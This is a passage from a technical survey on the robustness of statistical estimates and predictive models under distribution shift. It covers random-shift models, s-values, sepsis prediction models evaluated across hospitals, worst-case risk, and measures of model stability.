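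The model also explains why adjusting for covariates helps so little. If the covariates explain 4% of the variance of Z, they account on average for 4% of the squared gap between sites. Even a perfect adjustment would leave the other 96%, and a real adjustment adds noise because its weights are estimated.

Intervals that ignore distribution shift become less reliable as samples grow. We calculated how often a 95% prediction interval that assumes no shift would contain another site's average if δ were 0.1.

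| People at each site | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 22% |

Some evidence for the random-shift model comes from outside psychology. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, examine five years of daily sales of 50 items at ten shops. They transform the variables to make them uncorrelated, then divide each difference in means between two shops by the amount that sampling error would produce. Without a shift, these ratios would follow a standard normal distribution. Their distribution looks roughly normal but has a larger variance, as the model predicts. A few systematic differences between shops would have produced a few very large values among many ordinary ones.

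### Worst-case and typical shifts

Jin and colleagues use the observed covariate shift to decide how much to widen an interval for conditional shift. The resulting intervals cover the target's estimate far more reliably than those that allow only for covariate shift, and they are much shorter than worst-case intervals based on KL divergence.

Under the random-shift model, if the weights W do not vary much, the KL divergence of the new population from the old is about Var(W)/2. The most damaging shift of that size moves the mean by σ√Var(W), whereas the typical random shift moves it by σ√(Var(W)/J). The worst-case movement is therefore about √J times as large as the typical one.

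Suppose there are 1,000 cells and the weights have a variance of 0.1. The KL divergence is then about 0.05. The worst shift of this size moves a mean by 0.32 standard deviations, while a typical random shift moves it by 0.01. If the mean is 0.1 standard deviations from zero, the worst shift can reverse its sign at a KL divergence of just 0.005, a tenth of the divergence in this example. A random shift would have to move the mean ten times as far as it typically does, which practically never happens.

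The gap between worst-case and typical shifts is smaller when only a few groups can shift. In the job-training example, the population can only become younger or older, so a worst-case shift in the age mix changes the estimate no more than a typical shift of the same divergence. With K groups, the worst-case change is √(K − 1) times the typical one, or about 8 times for the 64 groups in Spini's analysis of Oregon. This is a reason to take directional s-values for a few factors more seriously than unrestricted ones. It also suggests that insurance would still reduce out-of-pocket spending in many states whose divergence from Oregon exceeds Spini's δ*, but only if those states differ from Oregon in no particular direction and the same kinds of people respond similarly.

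### The probability of a sign reversal

Under the random-shift model, the new mean is approximately normal with mean μ and standard deviation δσ. If μ is positive, the probability that the sign reverses is therefore about

Φ(−μ/(δσ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For small effects the s-value is about exp(−μ²/2σ²), so it depends on the same ratio, μ/σ. If δ is the same for all parameters, both measures rank them in the same order. But only the first is a probability, and it requires a value for δ.

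| μ/σ | s-value (normal data) | Reversal probability, δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.003% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.6% |

All four means would count as unstable by the 0.6 rule, but the last would hardly ever change sign unless random shifts were much larger than 0.2. An s-value of 0.98 may correspond to a negligible risk of a sign change or to a risk of one in six, and the analyst cannot tell which without some idea of how much populations differ.

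Directional s-values can rank parameters differently because they leave out variation within groups. If a programme has a positive average effect at every age, its s-value for age is 0. A random shift can still reverse the overall average effect, because responses can also change within each age group under the random-shift model.

For an average treatment effect, σ is also difficult to determine. If a random shift gives each person the same weight whether or not they receive the treatment, σ is the standard deviation of individual effects, which no experiment can measure. If outcomes in the two arms shift independently, σ² is the sum of the two outcome variances, which is easy to estimate, but σ is usually much larger than in the first case. For Oregon's 5.8-point fall in out-of-pocket spending, with δ = 0.1, the probability of a reversal is practically zero if σ is 7 points and about 20%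 if it is 70, the two values considered earlier.

### Estimating δ

Because one δ applies to every variable, an analyst can estimate it without outcome data from the target. Jin and Rothenhäusler compare the covariate means at the two sites and choose the δ at which sampling error and random shift together would account for the average squared difference.

For example, suppose each site has 1,000 people and five uncorrelated covariates differ by 0.12, −0.05, 0.08, 0.15 and −0.02 standard deviations. The average squared difference is 0.0092. Sampling error accounts for 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.002, which leaves δ² = 0.0072, or δ ≈ 0.085. A mean of 0.1 standard deviations would then have a 12% chance of changing sign.

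Five covariates are too few for a precise answer. By our calculation, the 95% interval for δ in this example runs from 0.04 to 0.23, so the probability of a reversal could be anywhere from 0.6% to 33%. Surveying more people would not help much, because the five differences would still be only five draws from the distribution of random shifts. With 50 covariates, the estimate of δ² would be about three times as precise.

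Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe two ways to estimate the strength of random shifts from a single data set. The first compares averages in the sample, such as average age or income, with known averages in the target population. The second compares several estimates of the same quantity, such as those from regressions that adjust for different but equally defensible sets of covariates. If the squared gaps between these estimates are four times as large as sampling error would produce, the analyst multiplies the variance of the final estimate by four, which doubles the width of its confidence interval. The estimates must use the data in sufficiently different ways, because nearly identical regressions will agree however much the population has shifted.

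### Whether s-values predict reversals

We found no study that tests whether findings with high s-values change sign more often at other sites. The replication data seem well suited to this test, because one could calculate an s-value for each hypothesis at each source site and count how often the estimate at the target site has the opposite sign.

Sampling error would make the results hard to interpret. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations everywhere and each site divides 80 people equally between treatment and control. Even without any distribution shift, about 19% of sites would find an effect with the wrong sign. Findings with a small μ/σ would reverse most often, as the s-value predicts, but any measure based on the t-statistic would predict the same. A convincing test would need large sites, or would have to show that s-values predict reversals better than μ/σ alone. Directional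 s-values would be the most informative, since they use information about groups that μ/σ does not contain.

### Systematic differences between sites

Some differences between populations are systematic. A hospital that specialises in geriatric care, for example, has older patients than other hospitals every year. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore extend the model to include a systematic shift in some covariates, followed by a random shift. They correct the systematic part by reweighting. For the random part, they combine information from both sites, because weights that matched every small difference in the covariates would partly fit noise.

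In the purely random case, they first predict each person's outcome from the covariates. They then average the predictions at each site and combine the two averages, giving the source average a weight of

(1/n_t) / (1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²),

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of people at the source and the target. With 1,000 people at the source and 100 at the target, the source average gets 91% of the weight if δ = 0 but only 48% if δ = 0.1. The larger the random shift, the more the analyst should rely on the target's own covariates, even though the sample there is smaller. A final correction uses the source's outcomes to remove errors in the predictions.

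To identify systematic shifts, they look for covariates whose means differ by more than a random shift of the estimated size would explain. They tested the method on three data sets:

- In the Pipeline data, the organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to replicate, so there was little reason to expect systematic differences. For one hypothesis, the new method's prediction error was up to 40% smaller than that of a standard reweighting method. Its intervals also covered the target's estimate much more reliably.
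- In the second data set, researchers had deliberately chosen 13 panels of participants that differed from each other. After correction for the systematic shifts, the remaining differences in covariates looked approximately normal in the five pairs of panels that Jin and Rothenhäusler show. Intervals from the new method covered the target's estimate at least 95% of the time for every panel.
- The third test predicted the share of people in a US state who earn more than $50,000, using incomes from another state. The new method was again more accurate than reweighting, but its intervals still contained the true share too rarely for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

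The state data are the hardest test because the samples are so large that nearly all of the error comes from distribution shift. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that incomes may shift more between states than covariates do, so a δ estimated from covariates would be too small. They propose repeating the analysis with a larger δ for the outcome. The size of the increase is a matter of judgement because it cannot be estimated from the covariates.

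Zhang and Rothenhäusler apply the random-shift model to a company that has full records from one shop but only summaries, such as average weekend sales, from the others. They train a predictive model on the first shop's records and adjust it part of the way towards the summaries. Adjusting it all the way is equivalent, in large samples, to reweighting the first shop's records to match the summaries exactly, as Gupta and Rothenhäusler did with averages in the job-training data. Under the random-shift model, a partial adjustment of the best size is at least as accurate as a full one, because summaries from a limited number of records contain sampling error. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) uses the random-shift model to help researchers decide which populations to collect data from.

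### Limits of the replication evidence

Jin and colleagues caution that their two projects consist of careful replications whose sites recruited participants in similar ways. Conditional shift is less likely to arise among laboratories that follow a common protocol than in a government programme that each region runs differently. It is therefore uncertain whether covariate shift would also limit conditional shift in such a programme.

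Recruitment can also make covariates uninformative. If a survey company fills the same quotas for age, gender and education at every site, those covariates will match by design. An estimate of δ based on them would be near zero, even if participants' income, health or political views differed across sites. Analysts should estimate δ from covariates that nobody deliberately balanced.

The random-shift model also does not fit cases where people choose to enter a study or programme for different reasons in different places. In Kowalski's comparison, for example, the people who gained insurance in Massachusetts were probably healthier than those in Oregon in ways that age, sex and language did not capture. Such a difference has a definite direction, so it can reverse the sign of an estimate even when random shifts appear small from the measured covariates.

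## A sepsis model moved between hospitals: changing practice with the patient population fixed

Two hospitals with similar patients can still order blood tests at very different rates because their policies differ. This is another systematic difference between populations, and it matters for a predictive model that uses test orders as inputs. Doctors usually order a test because they suspect something, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of disease. An order is much weaker evidence of disease at a hospital that tests nearly everyone.

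*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents an early method for estimating a model's worst-case risk with data from a single hospital. Its example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. The parameter is now the model's average loss, such as its error rate, which has no sign to reverse. The size of the shift is fixed instead, and the worst-case risk is the highest average loss that a shift of that size can produce.

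### Fixed and shifting variables

The method divides the variables into three groups. (The letters had other meanings in earlier sections.)

- Z stays fixed. In the example, it contains age, gender and whether the patient has sepsis.
- W may shift given Z. It records which laboratory tests the doctors ordered.
- V contains everything else, such as vital signs and test results. Its distribution given W and Z stays the same.

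The joint distribution is then

P(z, w, v) = P(z) × P(w | z) × P(v | w, z),

and only the middle term changes. This is narrower than the shift behind the conditional-shift s-value in the job-training section, which let everything except the chosen factors change.

Suppose 2.1% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, and doctors order a certain test for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of everyone else. About 11% of all patients get the test, and 11.4% of those tested have sepsis. Another hospital has the same kinds of patients and also tests 60% of those with sepsis, but it tests 22% of those without. There, 23% of patients get the test, and only 5.5% of those tested have sepsis. A model from the first hospital would overestimate the risk for tested patients at the second.

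A covariate shift cannot describe this change in test ordering. It can make tested patients more common, but the share of them who have sepsis stays at 11.4%. It can also change the patient population. When Subbaswamy and colleagues allowed a covariate shift, the 60% of patients on whom the model performed worst had a very different age distribution from the full sample. The age distribution stayed the same when they allowed only test orders to shift.

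For the result to describe a real change in policy, Z must include whatever influences both the test orders and the remaining variables. In the sepsis example's assumed causal graph, orders depend only on demographics and sepsis. But a doctor may also order a test because of a fever or a fast pulse, which belong to V. If the next hospital responds to fever differently, the distribution of V given W and Z will also change, whereas the method assumes it stays fixed.

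### The worst-case risk

Let μ(w, z) be the average loss among patients with W = w and Z = z. The analyst chooses a proportion 1 − α and looks for the subsample of that size with the highest average loss. A function h(w, z), between 0 and 1, gives the share of each kind of patient to keep. The worst-case risk is

R = max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α.

The condition keeps the same proportion of every group in Z, so the patient population does not change. As with dropped records, no kind of patient can become more than 1/(1 − α) times as common, and the KL divergence is at most −log(1 − α). For a subsample of 39%, these limits are 2.56 and 0.94.

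For example, take patients without sepsis who have the same age and gender. Suppose 11% of them get the test, and the model is wrong for 10% of the tested patients and 1% of the untested ones. Its overall error rate in this group is 2.0%. The worst 39% of the group includes all the tested patients, with untested patients making up the other 28 percentage points. The error rate is then

(11 × 10% + 28 × 1%) / 39 = 3.5%.

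The same number comes from the dual problem, which replaces the search over subsamples with a search over thresholds:

R = min over η of E[(μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊ / (1 − α) + η(Z)].

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best threshold η(z) is the α-quantile of μ within group z, so the worst 1 − α of the group lies at or above it. In the example, η is 1%, and the formula gives 0.11 × 9% / 0.39 + 1% = 3.5%. The dual is useful because statisticians already have methods for estimating conditional quantiles.

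### Estimating it

Neither μ nor η is known. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate both with machine learning and correct the result with actual losses, much as Spini corrects δ* with actual outcomes:

1. Divide the patients into several parts, and estimate μ and η for each part from the others.
2. Place a patient in the worst subsample if the estimated μ is above the estimated η.
3. Average the dual formula over all patients, adding (actual loss − estimated μ) / (1 − α) for each patient in the worst subsample.

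The usual confidence intervals are then valid in large samples if the errors in μ and η shrink faster than N^(−1/3), where N is the number of patients. Test orders complicate this because μ takes only a few values within each group, so many patients are tied at the threshold. Adding a tiny random number to each estimated μ breaks the ties and changes the worst-case risk by no more than the largest number added.

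Small subsamples need a lot of data because the standard error grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − α). Heavy smoothing can make δ* too large, and it does the most harm in small subsamples because it can hide a rare group with a high loss.

### A check at a second hospital

The data came from 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues held out 10,000 patients for evaluation, trained a random forest on the rest, and applied it to Hospital B, in the same health network. Doctors ordered white blood cell counts about equally often at both hospitals, but measured lactate in 23% of patients at Hospital B and 11% at Hospital A.

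As the worst subsample shrinks, the ordering rate within it rises, reaching 23% at 1 − α = 0.39. If only test ordering differs between the hospitals, and by no more than a subsample of this size allows, the model's accuracy at Hospital B should be no lower than the worst-case accuracy. The observed accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the worst-case estimate, well within the estimate's 95% interval.

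The check was worth making because an accuracy far below the interval would have revealed a serious problem with the estimate or its assumptions. But it was fairly easy to pass, since any accuracy above the worst case would also have been consistent with it. The check also covers only one point on the curve and one direction of change, so it can't show how the model would perform at a hospital that orders fewer tests or belongs to another network.

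The patients also differed slightly. At Hospital B, 2.8% had sepsis, a third more than at Hospital A. For a model that misses most cases, this difference alone could lower accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points. Some of the observed fall may therefore be due to this difference rather than to test ordering.

Matching the overall ordering rate doesn't guarantee a similar shift, because the shift also depends on which patients get the extra tests. With the hypothetical testing rates from earlier, 60% and 10%, a subsample of 39% could represent a hospital that tests a quarter of the patients without sepsis and none of those with it. Its overall rate would be 25%, close to Hospital B's, but no real hospital would test patients this way.

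### Accuracy when few patients are ill

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the model with one trained for stability, weighting each training record by the inverse of the probability of its test orders, given sepsis and demographics. In the weighted data, test orders are nearly unrelated to sepsis, so they are less useful for predicting it. As the subsamples shrank, the second model increasingly outperformed the original, although the difference was statistically significant only when 1 − α was 0.1 or less.

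Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the original model with qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The model was more accurate at every subsample size, even though the subsamples were the worst ones for the model and not for qSOFA. They conclude that the model is safe relative to the standard of care under a variety of testing patterns.

Accuracy is too weak a measure to support that conclusion, because a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of these patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model on 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly left 87.6% of the others alone. Its accuracy was therefore about 87%,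 ten points lower than if it had never raised an alert. Likewise, qSOFA could be less accurate than the random forest while catching more cases.

The method itself offers a partial remedy. Since Z includes sepsis, every subsample has the same share of sepsis cases as the full data, and the worst-case risk splits into two parts:

R = 0.021 × worst-case share of cases missed + 0.979 × worst-case share of false alarms.

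An analyst could report the two shares separately, but the share of missed cases would be uncertain because only about 210 of the 10,000 evaluation patients have sepsis. A 39% subsample contains about 82 of them, and a 10% subsample contains about 21.

A later study, *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), used a measure that depends less on prevalence, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The study evaluated a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 encounters from five hospitals. The AUROC was 0.986 overall but 0.919 in the worst 5% of the data. The researchers then searched the worst 10% for simple descriptions of the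 patients and found 13 subgroups. In one of them, people with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, the AUROC was 0.81. The analysis held no variables fixed, so it identifies patients the model serves badly but provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors changed their habits.

### Changing the odds of a test

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that it is hard to choose a plausible subsample size. They simulate a hospital where half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. If a subsample keeps a fraction 1 − α of a group with testing rate p, its testing rate can range from (p − α)/(1 − α), or 0 if that is negative, to p/(1 − α), capped at 1. With half of each group, doctors could be testing 54% of healthy patients and only 46% of sick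 ones. With less than 27% of each group, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

Their alternative is to change the mechanism that produces the test orders. With Y = 1 for sick patients and Y = 0 for healthy ones, the new policy is

log-odds of a test = original log-odds + δ₀ + δ₁Y.

δ₀ changes the testing rate for all patients, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients. For example, setting δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0 raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% among healthy patients and from 73% to 88% among sick ones. A parametric robustness set contains every distribution produced by values of δ₀ and δ₁ within a range the analyst chooses. The worst-case risk is the highest average loss under any distribution in that set.

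Thams and colleagues suggest showing the worst case to clinicians and narrowing the range if the policy is unrealistic. In the simulation, the model's original accuracy is 75%.

| Permitted changes | Worst policy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | Test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Test nobody | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | Test fewer patients in both groups | 69% |

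The result depends almost entirely on which changes the analyst permits, but a clinician can at least understand and dispute them. For example, the limit in the last row means that the overall testing rate can fall from 50% to no less than 30%. It is much harder to judge whether a 39% subsample is realistic. However, narrowing the permitted changes is risky because clinicians may rule out a policy that some hospital follows.

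The formula restricts only the change in policy. The original log-odds can depend on age and disease in any way, and the analyst can shift several mechanisms at once, such as patients' ages and test orders. To find the worst combination of shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the average loss by a quadratic function of the δ's. For a uniform change in the odds of a test, the linear coefficient is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same age and disease status. If the model makes more mistakes on tested patients than on similar untested ones, a small increase in testing raises its average loss.

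Thams and colleagues tried this on a classifier of simulated face images, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and glasses. The worst small shifts their method found lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A direct search over reweighted data was slower and found less damaging shifts, which left accuracy at 88.9% on average. They also drew 400 random shifts of the same size, and every one did less damage than a typical worst-case shift from their method. The section on replications describes the same gap between worst-case and random shifts.

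The quadratic approximation can be badly wrong for large shifts. At the largest size tested, it predicted an accuracy of 46.6%, when the true accuracy was 64.8%. Reweighting the data for the same shifts gave 62.5%, so it is sensible to search with the approximation and then check the answer by reweighting.

### Sepsis models in use

Hospitals have since produced much more evidence on sepsis models in practice, mostly about a commercial model from Epic Systems, whose record software is used for about half of US patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of the first version on 77,000 hospitalized adults. When predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis,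 and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability therefore seems to have come from doctors' own suspicions, so a model like this is likely to perform worse when ordering habits change.

The model's performance also depends on the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

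In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
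| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row comes closest to a pure difference in practice. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. The number excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and processes the sample. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis cases had no usable prediction, and the AUROC of 0.82 was calculated without them.

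The other rows can't separate the effect of practice from that of patient mix. The two systems with the highest AUROC also had less sepsis, and more of their cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is probably easier to predict. All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the results don't show what happens when a hospital adopts an unchanged model, the question Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria asked. The systematic review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* also warns against assuming that a model with good results on local data will work elsewhere.

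It is less clear whether the second version still relies on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by at most 0.02 when they counted only predictions made before a lactate order. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy in nine hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. It fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, but did not change for predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The drop may partly reflect a change in which patients were included, because a measure of precision that usually rises with the share of sepsis cases also went up. The result still deserves a closer look, because lactate is the test that doctors ordered twice as often at Hospital B.

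Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version at three hospitals without local adjustment. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they compared each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. The number of false alerts for every true one was 6 by the first method and 24 by the second. The first method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, so they have little time to trigger a false alert. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. A hospital's alert settings can therefore change a model's usefulness even if the patients and the test orders stay the same.

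These studies also show that disease status is hard to hold fixed. All three groups used the Sepsis-3 definition, either for their main results or as one of several, and it counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. A hospital that orders more cultures may therefore record more sepsis among identical patients. The choice of definition also affects the AUROC, which ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions in the nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied. To change practice while holding disease fixed, an analyst needs a diagnosis that does not depend on the orders under study, such as one made by physicians who review the full record.

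## How much shift a predictive model can take before its error is too high

The sepsis analysis fixed the size of a shift and looked for the highest average loss that it could produce. A hospital might instead name the highest average loss it would tolerate, t, and ask how small a shift could bring the model to that point. If L is the loss on a single case and its average is below t, then t − L has a positive mean. The average loss reaches t exactly when that mean reaches zero, so the smallest KL divergence that pushes the loss to t is

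−log s, where s = inf over λ of E[exp(λ(t − L))].

Namkoong and colleagues call this divergence a system's stability at the threshold t. High stability is good, whereas an s-value near 1 is bad.

### Equally accurate models

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and its users would withdraw it at 10%. The closest population with that error rate counts each wrong case twice and each right case 0.947 times. Its KL divergence is

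0.10 × log(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × log(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021,

which corresponds to an s-value of 0.98. The divergence is small because doubling a rare event moves little probability.

When the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, this calculation depends only on the two error rates. Every model with an error rate of 5% gets a stability of 0.021, so the score can't help choose between equally accurate models. Averaging the loss within groups first, as a directional s-value does, can give these models different scores. All four models in the table have an overall error rate of 5%.

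| Model | Error rate by group | Smallest KL divergence in the group mix that gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% for everyone | Impossible |
| B | 2% for 90% of people, 32% for 10% | 0.111 |
| C | 0% for 90% of people, 50% for 10% | 0.044 |
| D | 4.1% for 99% of people, 94% for 1% | 0.069 |

Model A is robust only to changes in the mix of groups. If people within each group become harder to classify, its error rate can rise as easily as the other models'.

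When the loss is graded, models with the same average error can differ in how much shift they can take. Suppose two models predict ambulance arrival times and are both off by 5 minutes on average. The first is off by 3 minutes on 80% of trips and by 13 minutes on the rest. The second is off by 3 minutes on 95% of trips and by 43 minutes on the rest. To raise the average error to 10 minutes, a shift must have a KL divergence of at least 0.58 for the first model but only 0.10 for the second.

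The threshold should be the same for every model under comparison. If it were instead set at twice each model's own error rate, a model that is wrong 20% of the time would have a stability of 0.105 and look five times as stable as one that is wrong 5% of the time. A weak model may also lose little accuracy under a shift because its accuracy was already low. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting trajectories, deals with this problem by comparing each model with a naive baseline as well as with its own performance without a shift.

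### Choosing between two models

The sign matters again when someone must choose which of two models to deploy. Let D be the loss of model 2 minus the loss of model 1 on the same case. Model 1 is the better choice when the mean of D is positive, and the s-value of that mean shows how small a shift would change the choice.

With a right-or-wrong loss, only the cases where the models disagree matter. Let a be the share of cases that only model 1 gets right and b the share that only model 2 gets right. The tilting formula then gives

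s = 1 − (√a − √b)².

In the table, model 1 is always wrong in 5% of cases and model 2 in 6%.

| Only model 1 right | Only model 2 right | KL divergence at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.0101 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0017 |
| 6% | 5% | 0.0005 |

In the first row, no reweighting can make model 2 better, because model 2 is never right where model 1 is wrong. In the second row, a divergence of 0.021 is needed to double model 1's error rate, but a twelfth of that is enough to make the models tie. So the choice between two models that perform almost equally well can be very fragile even if each model's performance is fairly stable, as with the top two chatbots on a leaderboard.

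A small shift can change which model has the lowest error without making the original choice much worse than the new best. Replacing K of n test cases changes each model's error rate by at most K/n, so a model whose error was within ε of the lowest remains within ε + 2K/n of the lowest. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for small covariate shifts. Under larger shifts, models that look interchangeable can make different predictions. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes two models, trained on different sets of sensors, whose predictions increasingly disagreed as conditions changed over time, although their accuracy stayed similar.

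*TRACE* (2026) considers a company that retrains a model on shifted data and wants to know how the model's loss on the original population will change. The method bounds the change with separate terms for generalization error, the difference between the two models, and the shift in inputs. These terms help find the cause of a problem, but the bound limits only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the loss will rise or fall.

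### How much data the measure needs

An analyst can estimate stability from test cases with the plug-in estimator described earlier. This is fairly easy for right-or-wrong losses, provided the test set contains enough mistakes. It is harder for costs and squared errors because they have no upper limit, so a few very large losses can dominate the average of exp(λL).

Namkoong and colleagues work out how fast the best possible estimator improves with the number of cases, n. They assume that large losses become rare at about the same rate as in a gamma distribution, a family that includes distributions close to the exponential. If m is the average of that gamma distribution, the error in the estimated stability shrinks roughly like

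n^(−1/2) if t is below 2m, and n^(−m/t) if t is higher.

Halving the error takes four times as much data at a threshold of 1.5 times the average, and sixteen times as much at four times the average. A higher threshold needs a stronger tilt, and once the threshold passes twice the average, 2m, the tilt is strong enough that exp(λL) has infinite variance and its sample average converges slowly.

This result is minimax, meaning that it concerns the estimator with the smallest worst-case error over the class of distributions. To prove that no estimator can do better, Namkoong and colleagues construct two distributions that have the same shape up to a very high loss and differ only above it. A sample of size n will rarely contain losses that high, so no method can reliably tell the distributions apart, even though their stability differs. For a fixed threshold, thinner tails make the problem harder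 because the sample contains fewer losses near the threshold.

All this assumes the analyst knows how quickly the tail decays. If that rate is even slightly uncertain, the error in the estimated stability can't shrink faster than 1/log n. At that rate, going from a thousand cases to a million would only halve the error. The heavy tails described earlier are worse, since they make the true stability zero at every threshold. A threshold close to the current average loss, or a loss with an upper limit, is therefore safer.

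### Queues and doctor visits

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on three policies for scheduling jobs on a single server. The cost of a job rises with the square of the time it spends in the system. The first policy is a simple rule that picks the job with the highest product of current marginal cost and service rate, the second is a neural network trained on simulations, and the third serves jobs in order of arrival. The threshold is about twice the network's average cost.

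| Policy | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The network had the lowest average cost, but the rule was slightly more stable at the main threshold, and its advantage grew at higher thresholds. The rule was also more robust than the network under five simulated changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals, though the researchers chose these changes themselves.

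Their other test used real changes over time. They trained three models on the 2015 National Health Interview Survey to predict whether a person with a low income had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They then averaged each model's loss over people with the same values of a few core variables, such as gender, education and health status, and let only the distribution of those variables shift. The threshold was an error rate of 44%. We added the third column, which allows any shift and can be calculated from the error rates alone.

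| Model | Test error | Stability, any shift | Stability, core variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.9% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

The unrestricted scores rank the models in the same order as their test errors. The restricted scores rank LightGBM last, and its accuracy did fall substantially by 2018, while the accuracy of the other two models stayed steady. LightGBM had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of that number changed over the years.

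The measure detected a problem here that test accuracy did not. But the core variables included home visits, and without them the measure might not have detected it. Logistic regression also scored far better than the random forest, although the two performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. An error threshold of 44% is also far higher than most users would accept, though LightGBM was the least stable model at every threshold they tried from 28% to 50%.

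### Allowing recorded values to change

Reweighting can't describe a faulty sensor or a patient older than anyone in the data. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore let each record change its weight and its values. Moving a record's features by a distance d and giving it weight w costs

θ₁ × w × d² + θ₂ × (w log w − w + 1).

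The weights must average 1, so the second term averages to θ₂ times the KL divergence. Stability is the lowest average sum of the two terms at which the weighted loss reaches t. A higher θ₁ makes corruption add more to that sum, and a higher θ₂ does the same for reweighting.

Finding the cheapest change is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. As with the exponential tilt, it reduces to a search over one number:

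sup over h ≥ 0 of h × t − θ₂ log E[exp(g(Z)/θ₂)].

Here g(Z) is the highest value of h × loss − θ₁ × d² that moving record Z can produce. If θ₁ is infinite, no record moves, and the formula gives θ₂ times the KL stability.

With a right-or-wrong loss, g(Z) depends on how far the record is from the nearest point that the model would misclassify. Equally accurate models can therefore differ in stability, even without groups. Suppose two models are each wrong in 5% of cases, and only corruption is possible. For the error to reach 10%, another 5% of records must cross the model's decision boundary. If those records are 0.1 units from the boundary for one model and 1 unit for the other, the second model is 100 times as stable.

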